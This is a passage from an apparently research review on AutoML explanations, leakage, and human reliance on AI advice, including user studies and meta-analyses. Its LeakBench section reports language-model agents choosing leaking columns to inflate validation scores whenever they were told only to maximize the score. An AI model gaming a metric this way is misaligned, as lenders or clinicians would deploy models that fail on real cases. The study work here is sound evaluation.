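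The theorem is also about the worst case. It shows that attributions guarantee nothing without further knowledge of the model, but they can still help, as the heat maps that found the sky and the bamboo forest did. To test attributions on real data, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They used attributions to predict whether changing an input would change the output, and whether raising or lowering the input would increase the output, then checked by making the changes. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all methods were close to guessing on images.

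They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. To find out whether a score depends on income near $80,000, the lender can vary the income and watch the score. If a tenth of the possible changes would move the score noticeably, 22 random tries have a 90% chance of including at least one such change. The number of tries needed grows quickly when several inputs may act together. In their example of a watermark made up of ten pixels, the user needs roughly 20,000 runs to detect the model's sensitivity to it more than 90% of the time.

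Correlated inputs cause a different problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes giving credit to groups of inputs instead. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are closely correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining, and avoid ties. If two inputs carry much the same information, some training runs produce a model that relies more on one and some produce a model that relies more on the other, so a ranking that is faithful to each model changes between runs.

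One study gives the example of a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. When only the random seed changes, Shapley values could rank income as the main factor in about half of the training runs and the ratio in the other half. The study found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 models nearly eliminates the flips, but leaves interchangeable inputs tied. If postcodes and another column carry the same information, whether an audit of a single model finds that it relies on postcodes may depend on the seed.

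All of this concerns honest mistakes, and people can also deliberately design models or explanations so that attributions hide what a model relies on.

### Leaks that raise the score

Leakage is the fault that an AutoML system is most likely to introduce by itself, because a leaking input improves the validation score. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The task was to predict at admission whether a patient would die in hospital. The data included columns that nobody could fill in at admission, such as the length of the stay and the procedures performed. The main experiments used synthetic data, so the team knew exactly which columns leaked.

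The simplest system in the test used no language model. It started with no inputs and repeatedly added whichever input most improved the validation score. It selected all three leaking columns in all ten runs, adding the first at about the third step on average. Using a different performance measure made no difference.

Bao and colleagues then gave the task to language-model agents, sometimes explicitly telling them to predict at admission and use no later information. The table shows how many runs used a leaking column.

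| Agent | Told only to maximize the score | Also told to predict at admission |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o, August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6-astra, September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Claude Fable 5.1 checked that the leaking columns would raise the score, then left them out because they would not be available at admission. This result comes from only three runs per condition, in a different setup from the other agents' runs. The August results are also less certain because the full logs no longer exist. The September results for the other two agents are still clear. Those agents could avoid the leak when they knew the prediction time, but they used it every time nobody mentioned one. A lender that asks such an agent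 only for the most accurate model should expect it to use leaking columns too.

The damage from leakage looks worse on some measures than on others. The AUPRC reflects how many of the patients that a model flags really die. For the plain optimizer, it was 0.47 with the leaking columns and 0.29 after the team removed them and retrained. The more common AUROC changes much less. On real records of 430,731 admissions, leakage raised the AUPRC by 0.38 and the AUROC by 0.07.

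This is because deaths are rare. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 patients die and that a model correctly flags 100 of them. Half of its warnings are right if it also flags 100 survivors, but only a fifth are if it flags 400. The AUROC, however, depends on the share of survivors flagged, which rises only from 1% to 4%. Someone who compares models by AUROC could easily mistake the effect of a leak for a modest improvement.

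### Checking names and checking sources

A list of forbidden column names, an obvious defence against leaks, failed when Bao and colleagues renamed the columns without changing the data. In one version the names were meaningless codes, and in another the leaking columns had harmless-sounding names, such as "severity index" for the length of stay. The name check had caught the leak in all ten runs with the original names, but caught it in none after the renaming. The plain optimizer selected the same columns as before because it uses only the numbers.

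Their other check ignores names. It records when each input becomes available and rejects any that arrives after the prediction time. An input that combines several columns counts as available only when all of them are, and the check rejects a combined input if nobody has declared its sources. It caught the leak in all ten runs under every naming scheme. It also caught a leak hidden inside a new column called "composite risk", which the name check missed. A program that dropped the flagged columns and retrained the model eliminated the leak.

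Clear column names may still sometimes help a language-model agent recognize a leak. A small agent used a leaking column in three of five runs with the original names, but in all five of its usable runs with meaningless or misleading names. These are too few runs to measure the effect.

The check on sources relies on its records, so it can't detect a false declaration or leakage that arises inside the code, for instance when a program rescales values using averages that include the test patients. Bao and colleagues decided themselves when each column becomes available, and independent clinicians have not yet confirmed their decisions.

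### Who would notice the debt-collection calls

Suppose the lender's table has a column for the number of debt-collection calls to each borrower. Of the 200 validation loans, 50 ended in default. Staff had called 45 of those 50 borrowers and 5 of the 150 who repaid. A model that predicts default whenever there was a call gets 190 loans right, or 95%, so the AutoML system ranks it above the configuration that scored 86%. But new applicants have never had a collection call, just as they have never had a reminder letter, so the model approves all of them. If a quarter of them default, it is right 75% of the time and misses every default.

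A list of the model's most important inputs, unlike an explanation of the hyperparameters, would put the calls at the top, and it would be faithful. Whether it exposes the fault depends on the reader. A data scientist from outside the company might find the list reassuring, because people who have had trouble with debts are a greater risk. That reasoning would be correct if the column counted calls about earlier loans, which the lender knows about when someone applies. A loan officer who knows that staff log calls about the current loan would see the problem at once. If the column were called "contact index", even the officer would have to ask what it was.

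Varying the number of calls and rerunning the model would confirm that the prediction depends on that number, but it would not show when staff record the calls. Deleting the top input may not solve the problem either. If the table also contains the number of reminder letters, which carries much the same information, a retrained model could use that column instead with hardly any loss in validation score. If each entry had a correctly recorded date, a program could reject both columns without any explanation of the model.

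The image experiments had similar results. Attributions help to find faults that lie in an input people can see and name, such as a background or a hospital tag, and they help mainly those who know enough to be suspicious of it. They do little to reveal wrong labels or a blur. How much a reader can conclude from an explanation in which nothing looks wrong therefore depends on how likely that reader was to spot a fault if there was one. Suppose that 20 of 100 models contain a leak, and that no reader raises a false alarm. An officer who spots nine leaks in ten would miss 2 of the 20, so 2 of the 82 models that look fine to the officer have a leak, or about 2%. An outsider who spots one leak in ten would miss 18, so about 18% of the 98 models that look fine to the outsider have a leak, barely less than the 20% before anyone read an explanation.

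## Experiments with people who use AutoML tools

The officer who spots nine leaks in ten and the outsider who spots one in ten are hypothetical. Experiments could show how often real users notice that a recommended pipeline is faulty, and whether explanations help them notice. Most experiments on AutoML have instead recorded how much users say they trust or understand a system, which is easier to measure.

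### The same pipelines with more information

Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in AutoML*, first watched four graduate students in computer science try four commercial AutoML tools for half an hour each. All four had trouble understanding what the tools were doing. "I have no idea what was done to the data," one said. The researchers then designed two additions that might help: charts showing the range of values in each column of the data, and a diagram of feature engineering, the step in which a system builds new inputs from existing ones.

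They tested these additions on 20 students with machine-learning experience. The students read packets of screenshots from IBM's AutoML system, which had produced four pipelines for deciding loan applications. The basic packet included the raw data, several performance measures and a chart of the most important inputs. An extended packet added either the charts of the data or the diagram. Every student saw the basic packet and one extended packet, in random order, and said after each whether they would use any of the four pipelines in practice.

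Of the 20 students, 3 would have deployed a pipeline with the basic packet and 16 with an extended packet. Average trust rose from 3.2 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and self-rated understanding from 3.6 to 4.0. Slightly more students would have deployed a pipeline with the diagram (9 of 10) than with the charts (7 of 10), but with so few people that difference could easily be chance.

At least 13 students changed their minds even though the pipelines were the same in both packets. Whether this was an improvement depends on the quality of the pipelines. If at least one was good, the basic packet had led 17 students to reject a useful model. If all four had a serious fault, the extended packets had led 13 more students to accept a bad one. We can't tell from the study which was the case, because the researchers planted no faults and measured only willingness to deploy.

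The charts of the data could have given students a good reason to change their minds. A column with impossible values would be a warning, so finding nothing odd is mildly reassuring. The diagram is less informative. It shows which new inputs raised accuracy as the system tried them, which helps explain a high score but doesn't show whether the score will hold up on new applicants. The students saw both packets, so they could tell what the researchers had added and may have guessed that it was supposed to make a difference. They also lost nothing if they deployed a bad pipeline.

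The same students sorted 27 cards, each naming a kind of information, by how important it was for trust. Performance measures came first, followed by charts of performance and a description of how the system prepared the raw data. The model's hyperparameters and the way the system searched for them came last. Two students said they would care more about these details if they were doing research instead of approving loans.

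The students ranked information about how the system engineered features 25th, although nine of the ten who saw a diagram of it were willing to deploy. What people say they need may therefore be a poor guide to what persuades them. Information about how the system had split the data into training and test sets came 24th, which is worrying because a bad split can inflate the performance measures that the students ranked first.

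### Feeling better informed

Zöller and colleagues tested their program, XAutoML, with the same 36 people whose information needs they had surveyed. Of these, 16 described themselves as data scientists, 11 as domain experts and 9 as AutoML researchers. Each person first looked at the usual output of an AutoML system: a text description of the best pipeline, its error on test data and a plot of the search's progress. They then used XAutoML to complete at least 16 tasks that involved finding information in its displays. Domain experts worked with data from their own field. Those in healthcare, for example, had a model that predicted strokes from 11 inputs.

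Everyone answered the same five questions before and after using the program, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Understands how good the model is | 3.23 | 4.49 |
| Understands what the model does | 3.03 | 4.34 |
| Has enough information to decide whether to use it | 2.43 | 4.26 |
| Has an idea of what happened during the search | 2.74 | 3.71 |
| Would trust a model built by AutoML | 2.77 | 4.00 |

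These are large gains, but participants always saw the usual output first, and it contained very little. XAutoML came with guided practice, and one of its designers conducted the interview. Almost any decent program would probably have raised the ratings under these conditions. Domain experts gained the least understanding of the search, moving only from 2.84 to 3.37. Participants completed 96% of the tasks correctly, so they could read the displays, but judging whether a model is fit for use is harder.

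Self-rated understanding is also unreliable. People who knew less about machine learning tended to say they understood the model better. When the interviewer asked what the model did, they repeated its purpose, and they stayed convinced it would work even when challenged.

Zöller and colleagues report that most domain experts quickly discarded the model the system suggested after looking at its performance and a simplified version of its rules. The researchers conclude that the program helps people identify invalid models, but they don't say how many experts discarded the model, or show that the discarded models were worse than the ones the experts preferred. Some experts may have made the same mistake as the imagined physician who rejected a model for using the patient's sex.

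One participant, an AutoML researcher, did find a real fault while using XAutoML to replay a search. The search was supposed to try longer and longer pipelines and then concentrate on the best ones, but towards the end it suddenly favoured very short pipelines. The researcher noticed this in the display in under two minutes, then checked the code afterwards and found a bug that forced the system to pick the shortest pipeline. This is only one case, and the researcher knew how the search should behave, but it is better evidence than any of the ratings that explanations of a search are useful.

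A smaller study, *AutoAIViz*, gave ten professional data scientists a display that traced each pipeline through its steps and settings. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 2.4 to 3.6. Their average trust rating rose from 2.7 to 3.3, but in a group of ten, a change that small could be due to chance. They answered 149 of 170 questions about the display correctly.

One question asked which pipeline was best. Four people chose the one with the highest score. Five chose a slightly less accurate one that had about half the disparity between groups of people and made predictions twice as fast. The tenth chose a pipeline with no disparity, but its AUROC was 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone would get these results. The study treated the question as a matter of opinion, so this choice did not count as an error.

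### Choosing among candidates

In *Model LineUpper*, Narkar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of choice more closely by asking 14 data scientists to pick one of 16 models that IBM's system had built from 11,553 loans made through LendingClub, an American lending company. The models predicted whether a loan would get one of the two highest credit grades. The researchers then presented three requests that might change the choice: an executive wanted a model that people could interpret, a loan officer wanted the model's reasoning to match lending experience, and the third request was to make fewer loans to people likely to default.

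All 14 participants looked at which inputs each model relied on. To satisfy the loan officer, most narrowed the list of models by other means and then favoured those that gave heavy weight to inputs such as the applicant's credit score. Two checked that their preferred model wasn't ignoring something important in lending. A few looked at explanations of individual predictions, and some thought the task too simple to need them.

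The participants found the program easy to use, but the study did not measure whether they chose well. The data may also have contained an accidental leak. Narkar and colleagues suggest that one model made mistakes because it gave too little weight to the monthly instalment. But the instalment depends on the interest rate, which LendingClub set according to the grade, so it would not yet be known for a new application without a grade. The paper doesn't discuss this. If the instalment was a leak, the model that gave it less weight may have been the better one to use, even though an instalment looks like a sensible input to a lending model.

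### Data scientists and faulty models

For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about problems that come up in their work. They then built six such problems into an exercise in which a model used American census data to predict whether a person had earned more than $50,000 in 1994. One problem involved replacing the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average. This imitates a common way of filling in missing values, and it led the model to rate 38-year-olds as especially likely to have high incomes.

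Eleven data scientists from a large technology company explored the model with one of two explanation tools. One tool uses a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each input, so users can plot each one. The other, SHAP, calculates Shapley values for a more complicated model. The researchers asked questions that pointed towards each problem, and counted a problem as found if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion, or wanted more tests.

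| Problem | Found by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit the present | 10 |
| A few errors are too little to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages replaced by 38 | 4 |
| Two columns with the same information | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer under three names | 1 |

The problem that most participants found was noticeable without any explanation. Only four questioned the ages, although the charts showed a spike at 38. One participant saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants were still fairly confident that they understood the charts, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Some also trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

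Kaur and colleagues followed this up with a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience. It used the same data and models, so everyone judged a model with planted faults. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated it as more ready than not, and only 18% gave it a low rating. At most 6% could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts meant.

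More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. But the correlation between experience and confidence in the model was only −0.27, so experience accounted for about 7% of the variation in confidence. One person with four years of experience saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts, while another with two months worried about the spike in the late thirties.

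This is stronger evidence of overreliance than the students' willingness to deploy, because here there were known reasons not to deploy. But everyone saw charts, so the survey can't show whether people would have been more or less willing to deploy without them. It also included no sound model for comparison. The researchers built the models themselves instead of using an AutoML system, but the results are relevant to AutoML because Model LineUpper used the same SHAP program to explain individual predictions.

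### Acting on the explanation

Two experiments recorded what people did with explanations as well as what they thought of them. In one, reported in the master's thesis *Should a machine be trusted?* (Jenytin, 2021), 258 people without specialist training predicted whether occupancy of a state's intensive-care beds would exceed a certain level in the next week. They made predictions before and after seeing an AutoML system's forecast, which was right in six of the ten tasks. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer. One group saw only the forecasts. The others also saw either Shapley values, the system's forecasts for earlier weeks, or a counterfactual showing how the data would have to differ to reverse the forecast.

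When people initially disagreed with the system, those without explanations switched to its answer 62% of the time, compared with 50% of the time for those shown Shapley values, 60% for those shown earlier forecasts and 57% for those shown counterfactuals. These differences were not statistically significant. People who saw counterfactuals reported the most trust, so measuring only trust would have wrongly suggested that counterfactuals increased reliance.

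The published totals don't show whether explanations helped people reject bad advice. The system was wrong in four tasks, but the totals don't separate switches to a right forecast from switches to a wrong one. People who seldom switched got more predictions right, though they may have been better forecasters to begin with. The experiment also covered only single forecasts, whereas someone who accepts a pipeline accepts all its future forecasts at once.

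Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, tested explanations of Bayesian optimization. They asked 213 people to adjust a simulated egg cooker to produce a soft-boiled egg. An optimizer recommended settings, some of them deliberately a little wrong, and participants had five attempts to correct them. Everyone cooked three eggs without explanations and then three with them. The explanations showed which settings to leave alone and roughly where to move the others. For an ostrich egg, the optimizer recommended an egg temperature of 32 degrees when the right answer was 34, and one explanation gave a range of 32 to 34.

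People succeeded with 29% of eggs without explanations and 54% with them. Whether the explanation was a chart, a list of rules or a sentence made no significant difference. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the eggs without explanations always came first. Still, the explanations probably helped, since they showed people where the recommendation needed correcting. Trust also rose, even though the explanations showed the recommendation's weaknesses.

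This shows that explanations can help people improve a recommendation, but participants could not accept or reject one. They had to change at least one setting before they could cook. Unlike the participants, a lender deciding whether to use a finished pipeline usually can't make five attempts and learn the result of each within seconds.

*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) tested explanations in DashAI, a program for building models without programming, on ten novices and ten experts to measure usability and satisfaction. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested whether people caught mistakes, but the mistakes were in data that an AI tool had extracted from documents. Explanations written by a language model let people check the data quickly but made them less likely to detect errors. The same could happen when a language-model agent explains a pipeline, though checking a fact against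 a document is a different task from judging a model.

### An experiment with good and faulty pipelines

None of these experiments measured how often people accepted good pipelines and rejected bad ones. Yet *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026) points out that people who receive an automatically generated pipeline still need to know whether its result is valid for their task. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes how researchers typically test whether trust is appropriate. They vary how trustworthy a tool is and measure how much people rely on it. For AutoML, they would mix sound and faulty pipelines and assign explanations at random.

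Researchers could start with loan records with known outcomes and prepare eight pipelines, four sound and four faulty. One faulty pipeline might use the number of debt-collection calls, another might be trained on wrongly labelled loans, and a third might be badly overtuned. They would test all eight on later loans that the participants never see. The sound pipelines should do better than the lender's present model, and the faulty ones should do worse. Both kinds should have similar validation scores, or participants could reject the faulty ones without reading any explanation.

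Participants should include both data scientists and loan officers, because they are likely to notice different faults. Everyone would see the validation scores. One group would see only the scores, and three others would each see one addition: a chart of the hyperparameters that mattered, a chart of the inputs that mattered, or a rationale written by a language model. Another group would get a chart with rearranged names, as in the survey by Kaur and colleagues. If that chart raised acceptance as much as the correctly labelled one, the chart's content could not be the reason. A further group could get a list of when staff fill in each column, which might expose a leak more reliably than an explanation of the model would.

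For each pipeline, participants would choose to use it, keep the current model or ask for a specific check. They need the option of a check because a suspicious data scientist would normally investigate before rejecting a model. Payment should depend on how the chosen model performs on the later loans. Participants should not know how many pipelines are faulty, and some versions of the experiment should include only a few faulty ones, since people who keep finding faults will become more suspicious than they would be at work.

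The table shows some possible results. The last column assumes that one pipeline in five is faulty in practice.

| Effect of the explanation | Sound pipelines accepted | Faulty pipelines accepted | Share of accepted pipelines that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Only raises confidence | 85% | 85% | 20% |
| Only makes people cautious | 35% | 35% | 20% |
| Helps people tell them apart | 85% | 25% | 7% |

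An experiment with only sound pipelines could not distinguish the explanation that raises confidence from the one that helps people tell sound pipelines from faulty ones, because acceptance rises to 85% with both. With only faulty pipelines, an explanation that just made people cautious would look helpful. Researchers need the acceptance rates for both sound and faulty pipelines, and can also use them to calculate measures of appropriate reliance.

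The experiment would have to be larger than most AutoML experiments so far. If an explanation reduced the acceptance of faulty pipelines from 60% to 45%, researchers would need about 170 independent judgements of faulty pipelines in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person judged four faulty pipelines, each group would need at least 43 people, and probably more, because someone who misses one leak is likely to miss the next. With six groups, the experiment would need at least 258 people, many of them professionals who are hard to recruit.

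## Experiments on reliance on AI advice

Researchers have run many experiments on whether people follow an AI system's advice about a single case, such as whether a hotel review is fake. This is a simpler problem than whether to rely on the recommendations of automated machine learning. The researchers know which advice is wrong, so they can test whether an explanation helps people tell good advice from bad or only makes them more willing to follow either.

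### Measuring appropriate reliance

In the usual design, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer with or without an explanation, and then answers again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether someone who ends up agreeing with wrong advice was right before seeing it or had already made the same mistake alone.

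They therefore count only cases in which either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both, and calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where only the advice was right

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where only the person was right

Perfect reliance would score 100% on both measures. Other studies, such as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), use the same formulas, but there is no agreed standard. Raees and Papangelis found three competing views of appropriate reliance across 22 studies.

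Suppose a newly hired loan officer practises on 100 old applications. At first, the officer and the lender's model are both right about 55 and both wrong about 5. Only the model is right about 30, and only the officer is right about 10, so the officer gets 65 right in total and the model gets 85. The officer then sees the model's advice and reconsiders the 40 applications on which they disagree.

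| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct advice | 21 of 30 (70%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Keeps a correct answer against wrong advice | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Right in the end, including the 55 | 80 | 84 |

With explanations, the officer gets four more applications right but is no better at telling right advice from wrong. Without explanations, the officer follows right advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time. With them, the rates rise to 90% and 80%, so the gap stays at ten points and the officer rejects wrong advice half as often.

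An officer who followed the model in the same number of disagreements, but chose them at random, would get 78.5 applications right on average when following it 27 times and 82.5 when following it 35 times. The real officer gets 1.5 more right in both cases, so the whole gain of four comes from following the model more often. This helps because the model is usually right when they disagree. If the officer were usually right instead, with 30 cases that only the officer gets right and 10 that only the model does, the same rates of following correct and incorrect advice would lower the final score from 74 to 70.

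Even with explanations, the officer gets one fewer right than the model alone, because the officer corrects two of the model's mistakes but rejects three of its correct recommendations. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out the general conditions under which a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. To do better than the model here, the officer has to correct a larger number of mistakes than the number of correct recommendations they reject. An officer who corrected five mistakes and rejected two correct recommendations would get 88 right.

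Both rates depend on how each case turned out, which is awkward for loans. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine two identical loan applications that get the same advice from an AI system. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice counts as appropriate in one case and overreliance in the other, though nobody could have told the applications apart. They prefer to call reliance appropriate when the AI is more likely than the person to be right, given what the person can know at the time. By that standard, an officer who can't distinguish the model's mistakes from its successes should follow it in all 40 disagreements, because it is right in three quarters of them.

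### Explanations that persuade

By 2020, several studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these studies would have done better without the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87% and the two together 75%. Anything that got people to follow the AI's advice more often would have raised their scores.

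The researchers chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 participants. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and some of these also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument. For the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and participants earned an extra bonus only if they scored above 90%, so copying the AI wasn't enough to earn it.

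On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI's highlights explained that answer. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the AI's answer and confidence alone in any of the tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, people caught somewhat more of the AI's mistakes with highlights, perhaps because most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Better explanations didn't help either, since accuracy was about the same whether a person or the AI picked the passages to highlight.

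Participants in this experiment saw the advice before forming a view, which may have made it harder to think independently. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem by having 200 people judge hotel reviews before and after seeing the advice. Half of the people saw highlighted words with the advice. The researchers picked reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. With highlights, people switched to correct advice 39% of the time instead of 30%. They kept correct answers against wrong advice 69% of the time instead of 72%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

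People followed right advice more often without following wrong advice much more often, which looks better than the officer's case. But each rate has a standard error of about three points, so the apparent improvement in telling right advice from wrong could be chance. After the advice, people were right 56% of the time with highlights and 54% without, hardly better than guessing. Average trust in the AI was practically the same in both groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the change in behaviour.

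More recent experiments have found similar patterns. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only which features mattered, but kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations led people to follow correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%), but how often they overrode wrong advice did not change significantly (40.0% to 37.7%). The share of appropriate decisions rose by two to four points. The paper warns against taking this as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, because explanations had about the same effect on how often people followed each.

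In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of advice and explanation by showing participants the AI's answer first and its explanation afterward. The 27 participants solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 49%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose after the explanation.

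People's reports of how much they rely on AI advice are only loosely related to how often they follow it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-rated reliance accounted for 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice. People who rated their reliance higher also used the explanations more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to rate it lower.

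### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, expressing each result in standard deviations to compare different tasks. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. On a test whose scores had a standard deviation of ten points, these differences would be about six points and two points.

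Explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference to either result. An earlier meta-analysis mentioned in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) also found no significant difference in performance between people with and without explanations.

When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations on average, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews rose from 55% to 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI alone. Their accuracy at identifying birds rose from 81% to 90%, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Campagner and colleagues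 describe a related "dominance trap" in clinical case studies, where a much stronger AI can make clinicians less likely to correct its mistakes.

These experiments mostly used older, predictive AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. AI agents found the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the minority of experiments that also tested AI alone, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

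This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That may be because language models write more useful explanations than the highlighted words of earlier studies, but greater deference to the AI would have the same effect. The loan officer's gain from the model also rises with explanations, from 15 applications to 19, although the officer's judgement does not improve. The researchers call the association exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. They report no similar association between explanations and outperforming the better of the person and the AI.

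### When checking is easier than solving

An average across hundreds of experiments can hide conditions under which explanations help. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed one in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as answering the question, so people had little reason to check.

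In five studies, a total of 731 participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

The mazes came in three sizes. In the small and medium ones, highlighted routes made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest, which had 50 squares on each side, people shown highlighted routes accepted wrong exits less often and were more accurate overall. Solving a maze that large takes much longer than tracing a highlighted route through it. The same route written out as "left, up, right, up" did not help, because it was laborious to follow.

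Making mistakes more obvious helped even more. When the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted wrong exits less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person and an AI make a better decision together than either could alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They support this with a table of 29 tests of explanations. In all 5 tests where the explanation made the answer easy to check, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 tests, they did not. In the remaining 3 they did, but people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation.

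The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking when the results were already known. One of their classifications now looks doubtful. They counted written arguments about law-school logic questions, as used by Bansal and colleagues, among the explanations that don't let people verify an answer. Cohen and colleagues returned to such questions in 2026 with explanations written by ChatGPT-5, and arranged for the AI to be right on six of every ten:

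| What people saw | Agreed with correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Both rates went up, as they should when an explanation helps people judge advice. People with the language model's explanations were also more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. Each group had only 20 people, and even the best group missed more than half of the AI's mistakes. Still, the result suggests that a good argument can make a logic question easier to check, since a reader can compare each step with the text of the question.

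The same approach failed on the visual puzzles. In a separate experiment, people who saw a language model's explanations corrected only 16% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. A verbal description of a pattern may be hard to check against a picture, much like written directions through a maze. So whether an explanation lets people check the advice depends on its form and the reader as well as the task.

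### Mazes, documents and loans

Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful, as long as it lets the person check the answer. For example, a route through a maze is good evidence even if the AI found the exit in a completely different way. This is an exception to the argument that a faithful explanation justifies relying on the output, because the person can check the answer without knowing how the AI reached it.

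However, checking an explanation may confirm a recommendation but be unable to refute it. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that goes through a wall doesn't prove that it has none.

A cited document can work in the same way. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that answers "Ulm" when asked where Albert Einstein was born, and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that says so. Likewise, if software reports that an applicant earns $80,000 and highlights the figure on a payslip, the officer can confirm it in seconds, provided the payslip is genuine. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong answers.

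Highlighting doesn't always let the reader check whether a system's answer is right. In a review that praises a film's special effects and then calls the film terrible, a system could highlight the praise and conclude that the review is positive. The highlighted words are in the review and are positive, but the reader has to read the rest to find out that the answer is wrong.

A loan forecast is harder to check than any of these. When the officer decides, nobody knows whether the applicant will repay, and two applicants with identical records may behave differently. A chart showing that income contributed most to an approval can help the officer notice that the recorded income is wrong, but if every entry is correct, the officer still has to judge the risk. Bansal and colleagues list an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted loan defaults with a model's help. These people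 predicted better than unaided people but worse than the model alone, closing about two thirds of the gap between the two.

### Checking an AutoML recommendation

As with a large maze, finding the configuration that an AutoML system recommends takes much more work than testing it. The lender's system trained 100 models, but a data scientist needs to train only two to check whether the recommended configuration beats the default. If the software provides its code, the data split and the random seeds, the data scientist can confirm that the models get 172 and 160 of the 200 validation loans right. Scoring both on loans that the search never used then shows whether the advantage was more than luck.

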